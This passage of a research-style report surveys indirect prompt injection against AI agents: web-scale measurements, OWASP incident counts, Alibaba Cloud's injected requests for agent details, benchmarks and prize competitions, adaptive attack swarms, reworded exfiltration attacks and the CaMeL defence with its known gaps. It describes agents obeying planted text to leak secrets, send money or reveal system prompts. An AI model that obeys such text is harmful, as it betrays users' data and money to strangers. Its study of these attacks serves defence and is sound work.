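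Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One injection was meant to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and several to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. Most of the injections seemed to come from individuals playing pranks or running experiments, and few if any used the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

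Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the counts were small, one person adding the same line to every page of a large site could account for the whole rise.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gives the totals that Google left out. Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

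The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. These results add examples of what people write, but they don't show how common injections are, because the researchers searched only for pages that matched their chosen phrases.

About half of the initial matches were false positives. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and examined the doubtful ones in context. They automatically accepted any match in an HTTP header, which is technical information that a server sends before the page and that visitors don't see. This seems reasonable, since a tutorial on prompt injection is unlikely to appear in a header. Just over half of the confirmed injections were in headers. Only about a third of the other matches were real, so a simple count of suspicious phrases on web pages would have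 been about three times too high.

Website operators wrote four out of five of the injections in Common Crawl, and fewer than 2% were in comments or other user posts. This differs from the usual picture of an attacker who slips text into somebody else's page, although a scammer can also run a website.

More than half of the 15,387 injections were meant to make a model produce rubbish, such as random numbers. Khodayari and Acharya class these as offensive, but many seem to be aimed at the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, so the people who wrote them may see them as self-defence. About 4,100 were meant to restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI. Only 157 contained destructive commands. Thirteen were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those were aimed only at the model's system prompt.

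Unit 42 used its own monitoring data and reports the share of injections with each aim, but not how many it found, how it detected them or how often its detection was wrong. In its data, 14.2% of injections were meant to destroy data, compared with about 1% for destructive commands in Khodayari and Acharya's data. Unit 42 also found that injections were most often placed in plain view (37.8%), whereas Khodayari and Acharya found that visitors could not see about 87% of theirs. Part of the difference probably comes from the headers, which Unit 42 doesn't list among its delivery methods.

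| | Google | Khodayari and Acharya | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | Its own monitoring data |
| Detection | Phrase search, then Gemini, then people | Phrase search, then fixed rules and two reviewers | Not published |
| False positives | Most of the first matches | About half of the first matches | Not published |
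| Result | 32% more malicious injections in three months, mostly crude | 15,387 injections, 13 of them seeking confidential information | Shares by aim, without totals |

The three teams describe similar material in very different tones. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "weaponizing" prompt injection, while Google sees experiments of limited sophistication. Unit 42 grades injections by intent, so it rates a hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database as critical, even though few of the systems that read web pages could delete one. Google also considered whether such an instruction was likely to work, which is more useful for judging the present danger.

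### What these searches miss

None of these figures covers email or private documents, so an attack like EchoLeak could not have appeared in them. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or opt out of crawling, which excludes most social media. Google plans to study social media separately. A website can also show its injection only to AI agents and give everyone else, including the archive, a normal page. Khodayari and Acharya add that their method misses instructions in pictures and may miss those in languages other than English.

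Searching for known phrases also makes attackers look less skilled than they may be. Both searches of Common Crawl would probably have missed a web page worded as innocently as the EchoLeak email. They found many crude injections, but they can't show that skilled ones are rare.

The figure of one page in 124,000 would describe an assistant's risk only if the assistant read pages at random and attackers placed their text at random. But attackers can put their text where a particular agent is sure to look. Cline's triage bot read the title of every new issue, so an attacker only needed to open one issue with injected text in its title.

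We also can't tell from Khodayari and Acharya's data whether injection is becoming more common. They looked up older copies of the pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. The injections on the other third may be new, but that doesn't establish an increase. The researchers didn't look for pages that had lost an injection during the year, and there may have been many. When they revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in the main HTML had disappeared, for example because a job advert had expired.

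### Signs of criminal interest

About 6% of the injections in Unit 42's data were attempts to make an agent spend money. Hidden text on two sites told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Text on other pages was meant to make agents buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid service or donate. A site impersonating a popular betting company had footer text telling AI systems that it was the official site, which could lead an assistant to recommend it.

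The security company Forcepoint also found attempts at payment fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One page gave full details of a PayPal transaction, and another used its metadata to direct agents to a donation link. Unit 42 describes very similar pages, so the two companies may have found some of the same ones. Forcepoint also found a widely distributed injection that seemed to be a test, perhaps to identify vulnerable systems before a more serious attack.

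Shared wording is weak evidence of an organised group, because site owners may copy a line they have seen elsewhere. Khodayari and Acharya found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they studied, including many harmless ones. Forcepoint argues that the same wording on several domains suggests organised tools, but neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Neither Unit 42 nor Help Net Security reports that any agent made a payment.

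Software packages provide better evidence that criminals are interested. The thieves behind the TrapDoor packages and the Miasma worm planted instruction files for coding agents as part of real attacks. Those files reach developers through packages and code repositories, so a search of ordinary web pages would probably miss them.

### Did the models obey?

Searching web pages for injections doesn't show how the AI systems that read them responded, so Khodayari and Acharya tested 100 of the injections they had collected, each with different wording. They gave the pages to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked by hand whether each model had followed the injection instead. The models followed it in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

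Models followed the injection more often when the researchers reduced the page to plain text (3.9% of runs) than when they supplied its HTML (1.1%). HTML can show that a passage is in a comment or hidden from visitors, but in plain text the same passage looks like any other sentence. Developers often convert pages to plain text because it is shorter, but they could remove the hidden passages first.

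However, in 20% of the HTML runs, the model produced no usable answer, mainly because the page was too long for it. These failures partly account for the HTML figure, but they don't show that the model resisted the attack.

Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of the injections in plain text. Across all formats, commercial models whose developers don't publish their size obeyed the injection in only five of 800 runs and pointed it out in a quarter of the 800. In six runs across the whole test, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

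These results are mostly for crude injected text, in a task where the model could only write a summary. Khodayari and Acharya did not test agents with tools, which may be more or less likely to follow injected instructions and could do more harm if they did.

### OWASP's votes and incidents

OWASP has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks for applications built on language models. It ranked the risks by expert judgement alone until the 2026 edition, for which it also used records of real incidents (OWASP, 2026).

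Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to categorize. The incident data counts for a quarter of the final ranking, and practitioners' votes count for the rest. The project's leaders chose this balance so that one unusual year of data could not override the experts.

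Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest LLM risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Its first place therefore mainly reflects what security staff worry about.

The opposite happened with misinformation, OWASP's term for false or misleading output that seems credible enough for people or other software to act on. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked it near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh.

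OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to good security work. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it writes. Invicti, which sells security software, agrees and concludes that low numbers mean the defences are working.

### Why is the count so low?

Defences surely prevent some attacks, but the low count can't prove that they are the main reason it is low. If we take a high count as evidence of serious risk and a low count as evidence of successful defence, no count could show that the risk is small. A better test would count the attacks that defences blocked and compare well-protected products with poorly protected ones. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs mentions such figures in its account of the list.

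Some evidence also points against this explanation. Copilot's defences could not stop EchoLeak, and Microsoft took months to repair them, yet nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Either few attackers tried to exploit flaws like it, or nobody noticed those who did. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, any defences keeping the count low must be mostly outside the model.

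Incidents may also be under-reported. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak might never notice it, and even Cline's investigation did not establish how the thief obtained its token. Some flaws, such as the one in Kiro's server list, may never enter the main public databases, because vendors don't have to give each one a CVE.

Nobody has measured how many incidents go unreported, and the share probably varies by type of attack. A company may not notice that someone has copied a document, but most people would notice a missing $5,000. If injected text often made agents send money, complaints to banks and payment companies should eventually reveal it.

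How OWASP sorted its incidents may also have affected the count. Its categories overlap, since prompt injection is often the method and another item on the list is the result. A classifier could reasonably file EchoLeak under sensitive information disclosure, second on the list, or Cline under supply chain risks, fourth on the list. If the classifiers often did this, prompt injection would look rarer than it was.

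The word "incident" is also ambiguous. Vulnerability databases record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and the public collection *genai incidents* accepts laboratory demonstrations and newly disclosed flaws alongside real breaches. More work by security researchers can therefore increase the number of "incidents" in such records, the opposite of the effect OWASP describes.

The simplest explanation is that few people have been harmed yet. Google says attackers weigh what an attack requires against what they stand to gain, and that they used to consider indirect prompt injection exotic and difficult. Even when an attack fooled an AI system, the system often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. A thief who can already steal passwords with a fake login page has little reason to use such a method.

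This explanation best fits what researchers have found on the open web, where most injections are crude and very few seek private data. It is less convincing for email attacks, which that research doesn't cover and which victims might not notice. Defences may well explain part of the low count for the best-protected products, but that explanation has the least direct evidence.

A small number of past victims is also a poor guide to the risk of giving an agent access to a bank account, because until recently few agents had such access. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI systems become more capable and attackers use agents to automate their work. Whichever explanation is right, OWASP recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the model can do when that happens.

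### Alibaba Cloud's questions for AI agents

In early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, admitted sending instructions to its customers' AI agents. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro had been using the company's command-line tool for managing accounts through an AI agent for about an hour when many of his requests began to fail. Some of the error responses contained a long English text addressed to the agent.

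The text was written as a request from an "analysis proxy" that needed information about the client. The request covered the computer's login name, the email address the developer used for his code, the computer's public internet address and the location of the project's code. It also covered which agent and model he was using, the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use. As the developer pointed out, Alibaba Cloud needed none of this to answer his requests.

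He first checked whether someone else had inserted the text. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), he repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, a digital credential that identifies its domain. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his computer had no extra certificate that would have let someone intercept and alter the traffic.

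He then found that the text appeared only when a request contained the exact string that identifies the official tool. With a slightly different string, he got an ordinary error. These checks suggested that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's service rather than a tampered copy of the tool. But the checks all came from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the responses on 2 December. It said that frequent requests from an AI agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would use any information it gathered only for security. This does not fully explain the responses, because the developer later received the same text after a single request. The service may have flagged his account or connection after his earlier hour of heavy use, but nobody has confirmed this.

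The company promised to stop sending such prompts and to use countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of abuse. The Hacker News could not establish whether the change was complete. The developer did not supply any of the information or contact the address in the text. There is no evidence that his agent or anyone else's complied, although Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

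The case clearly belongs in the first of the four counts, since the company admits sending the text. Whether it belongs in the second depends on what counts as harm. Many websites use injected text to identify AI visitors, and Alibaba Cloud describes a similar purpose. But the company asked for far more than it needed to tell a person from a program. Invicti notes that an agent's instructions and list of tools also help an attacker write an injection that works on that agent.

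### Why a genuine sender isn't enough

A valid certificate shows who sent a message and lets the developer's computer detect whether anyone changed it on the way. It does not show that the sender is entitled to what the message asks for. Alibaba Cloud may decide whether to answer a request about a customer's account, but only the customer can give the agent permission to share files from the customer's computer.

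An agent that obeyed every verified service would confuse these two kinds of authority, as Hardy's compiler did. Letting the agent trust text from well-known companies would make this worse, because the companies a developer uses every day would gain access to everything the agent can read.

A genuine service can also deliver text written by strangers. GitHub's certificate would have been valid for every issue title that Cline's triage bot read, including a malicious one.

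The agent can still use the service's reply. An error response may correctly indicate that the service has refused a request, and the agent can pass that on to the user or try again later. If the response also includes a request for information from the user's computer, the agent should show that request to the user before sending anything. Software outside the model can enforce this by blocking private data from going to any address the user hasn't approved, even if the request came from a company the user already pays.

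## Tests of how often AI systems obey injected instructions

Khodayari and Acharya's figure of 1.6% came mostly from crude text and models without tools. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a mailbox or a bank account needs to know how often the agent, equipped with tools, would obey text that a determined attacker wrote for it. Researchers estimate this by attacking agents in simulated offices, banks and software projects. Their results range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model, and much of the variation comes from differences in what each test counts.

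### A bill, a bank account and a planted instruction

To test how often an AI agent obeys injected instructions, researchers give it a legitimate task and plant instructions where an outsider could have written them, with the aim of achieving an attacker's goal. They then check whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become the best-known design. It simulates an office with email, calendar and files, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In one bank task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. One of the attacker's goals is to make the agent send money to the attacker's account. The test puts the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read during the task, such as the bill. The agent uses simulated banking tools, and ordinary software compares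 the accounts before and after to check whether the agent made the payment the user wanted and whether it sent money to the attacker.

A second language model could judge the outcome instead of a fixed check, which would make new tasks easier to add, but an injection might fool it too. The two methods can also produce different results for the same runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, a model judged that the attack had succeeded in 19.6% of attacked runs, while a fixed check found 15.4%.

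Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired every task with every goal in the same setting. This produced 629 test cases: 240 in the office, 105 in Slack, 140 at the travel agency and 144 at the bank. By 2026 the collection had grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo produces three figures. Usefulness without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes. Usefulness under attack is the share of the paired cases in which the agent completes the user's task with none of the side effects the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The last two don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can get confused and stop before completing either the user's task or the attacker's goal.

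An attack success rate means little without figures for how well the agent does its assigned tasks. An agent that refuses to open any file would get a perfect security score but be useless. A model can also seem secure because it is too weak to carry out an attack. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often tried to follow the attacker's instructions and failed.

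The mix of test cases also affects the measured success rate. One defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, which cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked largely because many of the users' tasks only involved reading something, while the attacker needed to send or change something. The defence could not help in the 17% of cases where the user's own task required the tools the attacker wanted. A purchasing manager whose assistant answers suppliers' emails is in that position every day.

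### Competitions with prize money

Fixed attacks go out of date quickly. By mid-2025 they no longer worked on leading new models, according to the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). People can invent new attacks, so the security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which anyone can attack anonymised agents for prize money.

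The largest competition with published results ran for a month in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

The organisers' rates are higher, at 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent and 27.1% for indirect injection. They counted successes per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts. Many of the direct attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to injection. In one scenario, participants tried to make a shopping assistant buy a gun for a user, although it had information that the user was 14.

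*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from 27.1% is not evidence of progress, because the second competition set a harder goal, used different models and counted every attempt.

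Participants had advantages that real attackers rarely have. They could read the conversation up to the point where the agent would see their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates they measured as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The rules did not let participants watch the agent's response and follow up, so the limit doesn't apply to attackers who can.

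The share of attempts that succeed also doesn't show how many scenarios a model can fail in. Only one attempt in 200 worked on Opus 4.5, but together the participants beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Successful attacks were often reusable. The researchers took 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

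Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer three-week challenge as the largest and most realistic yet. It pays people to attack agents in the software that customers use. Kurakin and colleagues write that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude now fail less than 1% of the time on attacks saved from the earlier rounds.

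### A small chance, repeated

Even a success rate below 1% can be unsafe, because small chances add up over many attempts, as they did for the scammer who submitted 100 versions of an ad. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
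|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a model is made ten times as resistant, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts. This is a serious obstacle when each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but a small one when a program can write and send the attempts as emails.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can be far off. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards outside the model, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and near certainty long before 200. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

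The most likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 1%, so the formula gives 63% after 100 attempts. But the attacker will succeed in about 87% of the vulnerable half and none of the other half, which makes 43% overall. More attempts can't raise that above 50%. The setting also matters a lot. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 worked.

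Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker, who can learn from each failure. Attacks on different victims are linked too, because companies that use the same assistant have the same weaknesses, so a text that works on one will probably work on many. The formula may exaggerate the danger to a single company, but it can also lead the assistant's developer to overlook the possibility that nearly all its customers become vulnerable on the same day.

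### What the newest developer figures count

Developers now publish the rates at which their models obey injected instructions in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. To interpret a rate, readers need to know the number of attempts and whether filters or other safeguards outside the model were running.

| Model | Attacks | How attempts count | Safeguards outside the model | Attacker's success |
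|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated, by OpenAI | Each one separately | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 saved from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | Up to 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive, against a coding agent | 200 per scenario | Not given with the figure | 0.41% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show whether Astra or Fable 5 is safer. Astra's own rate also varies by test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both of the model's figures, and the second is about 40 times the first. Part of the gap comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. The rest presumably comes from the attacks, since Gray Swan's had all been chosen from competition entries.

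The Fable 5 figure is harder to interpret. It comes from a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model by the company Digital Applied (2026), and the summary's wording fits two readings. If 0.41% is the chance that one attempt succeeds, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more resistant. Anthropic has also replaced Fable 5 twice since June, most recently with Fable 5.2 in November.

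Google's newest evidence on Gemini is an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues on four versions of the model. They switched off Google's protections outside the model, so their results apply only to the model, not the product people use.

### Attackers that learn

Gray Swan's saved attacks were written for earlier models, and replaying them on Astra gives attackers no chance to adapt to it. Adapting can make attacks much more successful. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks a language model kept revising beat twelve published defences, with success rates rising from nearly zero to over 90%.

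A very high success rate for adaptive attacks, such as 90%, applies to the particular defences, attacker and number of attempts tested, and it would be a mistake to assume it holds for every product.

Kurakin and colleagues built a swarm of AI agents, divided into teams, to test whether the best models of late 2026 still had this weakness. Each agent proposes an injection, sees how the target model responds and how close the attempt came to the goal, and tries again. The agents can look up the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. The search stops when an agent succeeds or the budget runs out, and a successful text can help later searches.

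The test has 100 scenarios, and in each one the attacker's goal is a random action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record someone's vital signs. An attack counts as successful only if the agent uses the exact tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the right details.

Most earlier tests used harmful goals, such as stealing data. The researchers chose mostly harmless ones because a model might refuse to steal data just because it recognises theft, which wouldn't show that it can tell a stranger's instruction from its user's. However, a model may reasonably be less careful about a harmless request, so an attack that succeeds in these tests doesn't prove that the same attack could steal data. Kurakin and colleagues answer that harmless steps can add up to a harmful attack. For example, a ransomware attack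 can consist of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are all routine tasks on their own.

The swarm could still succeed against even the most resistant models when it used its strongest attackers. Every target became less resistant when the attackers used a more capable model. A published rate can therefore become outdated as attackers get better tools, even if the tested model doesn't change.

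### The same theft in different words

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found that a few changes of wording could be enough for an attack to succeed. They gave six models a made-up secret, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted address, and a web page to summarise, which contained the attacker's text. An attack counted only if the model leaked the secret after reading that page but not after reading a clean version. The tools only recorded what the model tried to do, so nothing left the researchers' computer.

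GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack in all 200 trials. The researchers then kept the same goal but described leaking the data as a routine part of the job. Two of the reworded attacks worked in all 20 of their trials, while two others never worked. Rewording also sharply raised the success rate on four of the other five models. The exception, a small Mistral model, had already leaked data in 26% of trials with the plain attacks.

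Rahman and Kim tested whether the new wording worked by getting GPT-4o to disobey the rule about the secret. They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it does, and deleted the rule. The plain attacks still failed every time, and the success rate of the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. So the rule was not why the plain attacks failed, and the reworded ones hadn't needed to overcome it. The researchers conclude that the model followed text if it looked like part of its task and ignored it otherwise.

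Such rules can still help. When the researchers listed the forbidden actions and added that the secret must not leave "in any form", the reworded attacks failed in all 120 trials. The list alone let 48.8% through. A developer could easily ship the broad rule after seeing that no attacks succeeded, but Rahman and Kim doubt that it would hold up against new wordings.

They also measured how much effort an attacker would need. They wrote five versions of one successful attack, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. An attacker who picked one version at random would succeed 52% of the time, rising to 82% with two versions and 96% with three. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from just five texts. The researchers also wrote 13 new pages around different ideas, but none worked in 130 trials. As in Gray Swan's competition, attackers gained most from a template that already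 worked.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it took only one step in this test, so we can't infer from its rates how a current agent would do. When Rahman and Kim tested ChatGPT with some of the pages that had worked against the model, it leaked nothing in 48 trials. They couldn't tell whether a filter, a different model or something else had protected it.

### Training against injection

Training has made models less likely to obey injected instructions. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and says it used the attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. It continued the method with GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. TechRepublic points out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* that such percentages don't give the probability of a real breach.

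OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra might only have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style of attack. This is less of a concern because the success rate within 15 attempts also fell, from 27.0% to 8.5%, on Gray Swan's attacks, which people outside OpenAI supplied. That improvement was smaller than the one on OpenAI's own test. The two tests measure different things, but we would expect a smaller improvement if some of the training did not carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

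Anthropic's models have improved too. In Digital Applied's summary, Fable 5's rate in coding is lower than the 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every injection test.

General ability alone doesn't seem to make a model resist injected instructions. Kurakin and colleagues found that the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted poorly, although they score well on other benchmarks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a model's score on hard science questions was only weakly related to how often attacks on it succeeded. A company that switches to a cheaper model of similar ability may therefore lose protection without noticing.

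Training can also work very well against one kind of attack and hardly at all against another. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a version of a small Llama model trained to resist injection. It ignored a standard injection in all 20 trials, whereas the ordinary version obeyed every time. But with the reworded attacks, SecAlign leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the ordinary version. The difference is too small to show that the training made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. SecAlign's developers had trained it to handle text, not to use tools, so this test was harder than the one they had prepared it for.

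### What a low rate leaves out

Even a score of zero, such as the one Willison discussed in August, has a margin of error. Rahman and Kim found no leaks in 48 trials of ChatGPT, but they calculated that the true leak rate for those attacks could still be as high as 7.4%. More trials would narrow that range, but only for attacks like the ones they used.

An average attack success rate also counts all successful attacks equally, whether the agent marks an important email as read or sends the company's contracts to a stranger. If an operator removes the agent's access to the contracts, the rate may hardly change, but a successful attack will do much less damage.

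Most of these tests end after one task, or even one step, but many agents now keep memories. In a survey of work up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that measures attacks lasting from one session to the next. Yet researchers had already planted false entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. If an agent saves part of a poisoned page on Monday and acts on it on Friday, a test that ends on Monday will record that the agent resisted the attack.

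## CaMeL: separating untrusted text from the power to act

The rates in these tests all depend on how a model responds to hostile text. CaMeL is designed to limit what an agent can do even after a model obeys an injected instruction. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

CaMeL extends an idea from Willison (2023), who proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that an assistant be divided between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can have a summary of an email displayed without reading the summary itself.

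Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. If the quarantined model has to find an address in an email, text in that email can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then takes the action the user wanted, but with the wrong recipient. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

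### Sending a report to Bob

Suppose a user tells an agent built this way to "send the report to the address in Bob's email". The privileged model receives that sentence and descriptions of the available tools. Before the agent opens any email, the model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Bob's latest email, has the quarantined model find an address in it, fetches the report and sends it to that address.

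An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which must answer in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.

The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities. A value made from other values inherits their origins, so the address still counts as outside text even though a model inside the system produced it.

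Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that a developer has written for that tool. The policy receives the proposed action, its details and the records for those details. In this example, the policy allows the agent to send files to the user's trusted contacts, lets the user decide about any other address, and forbids sending confidential files outside the company.

| What Bob's email contains | What happens |
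|---|---|
| An address on the user's list of trusted contacts | The agent sends the report without asking |
| An unfamiliar address, and the report is not confidential | The user sees the address and decides |
| An unfamiliar outside address, and the report is confidential | The interpreter blocks the message |
| An injection that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address | The policy treats it like any other unfamiliar address |
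| An injected instruction to forward the whole mailbox | Nothing, because the program has no step that does this |

An attacker could still have the report sent to the wrong trusted contact, because the policy checks only whether the user trusts the address and cannot verify that it belongs to the contact Bob meant.

### What the design guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define CaMeL's main guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. The agent can use tools only as laid out in a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can supply values for the plan, but it can't add a step. CaMeL's other guarantee is that the interpreter applies the policies to every tool call, which limits what an attacker can do with a false value.

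Outside text can also decide which branch of the plan runs. If the user had asked the agent to send the report only if Bob had approved the budget, the program would contain one branch that sends the report and one that doesn't, and whoever wrote the email could choose which one ran. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation.

The protection from control-flow integrity therefore depends on the plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a task where the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could use any of them. With the policies switched off, the plan gave no protection, even though every step was in it.

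The guarantees also rest on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The user's request is trustworthy | The user pastes in text that an attacker wrote |
| The system knows which sources to trust | It trusts a calendar to which strangers can send invitations |
| Every action goes through the interpreter | The agent also controls a browser that the interpreter doesn't check |
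| The policies match what the user wants | A policy lets the agent send any file to any contact |
| The interpreter records everything that influenced a value | A value loses the record of its origin |

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the calendar and browser examples and lists the conditions for a broader group of agents that plan before they read.

CaMeL's software doesn't fully meet the last condition. Garby and colleagues found that putting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make it count as trusted. The interpreter can also miss information that a program reveals by leaving a value unchanged. If a program changes a public value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance isn't low, but the interpreter still treats that value as public. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues wrote that their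 extension of the interpreter still missed some cases of this kind. Neither paper reports an attack on real users, and CaMeL is a research prototype.

Debenedetti and colleagues did not prove mathematically that their interpreter enforces its rules, but they called this a crucial next step. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that its interpreter enforces its rules, using software that checks each step of the proof.

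Dongol proved or refuted the security of 25 small example agents in a similar way. An agent passes if an attacker can learn no more about secrets by injecting text than by sending ordinary messages to an agent that ignores injections. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore pass even if an injection makes it send the calendar, since the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting.

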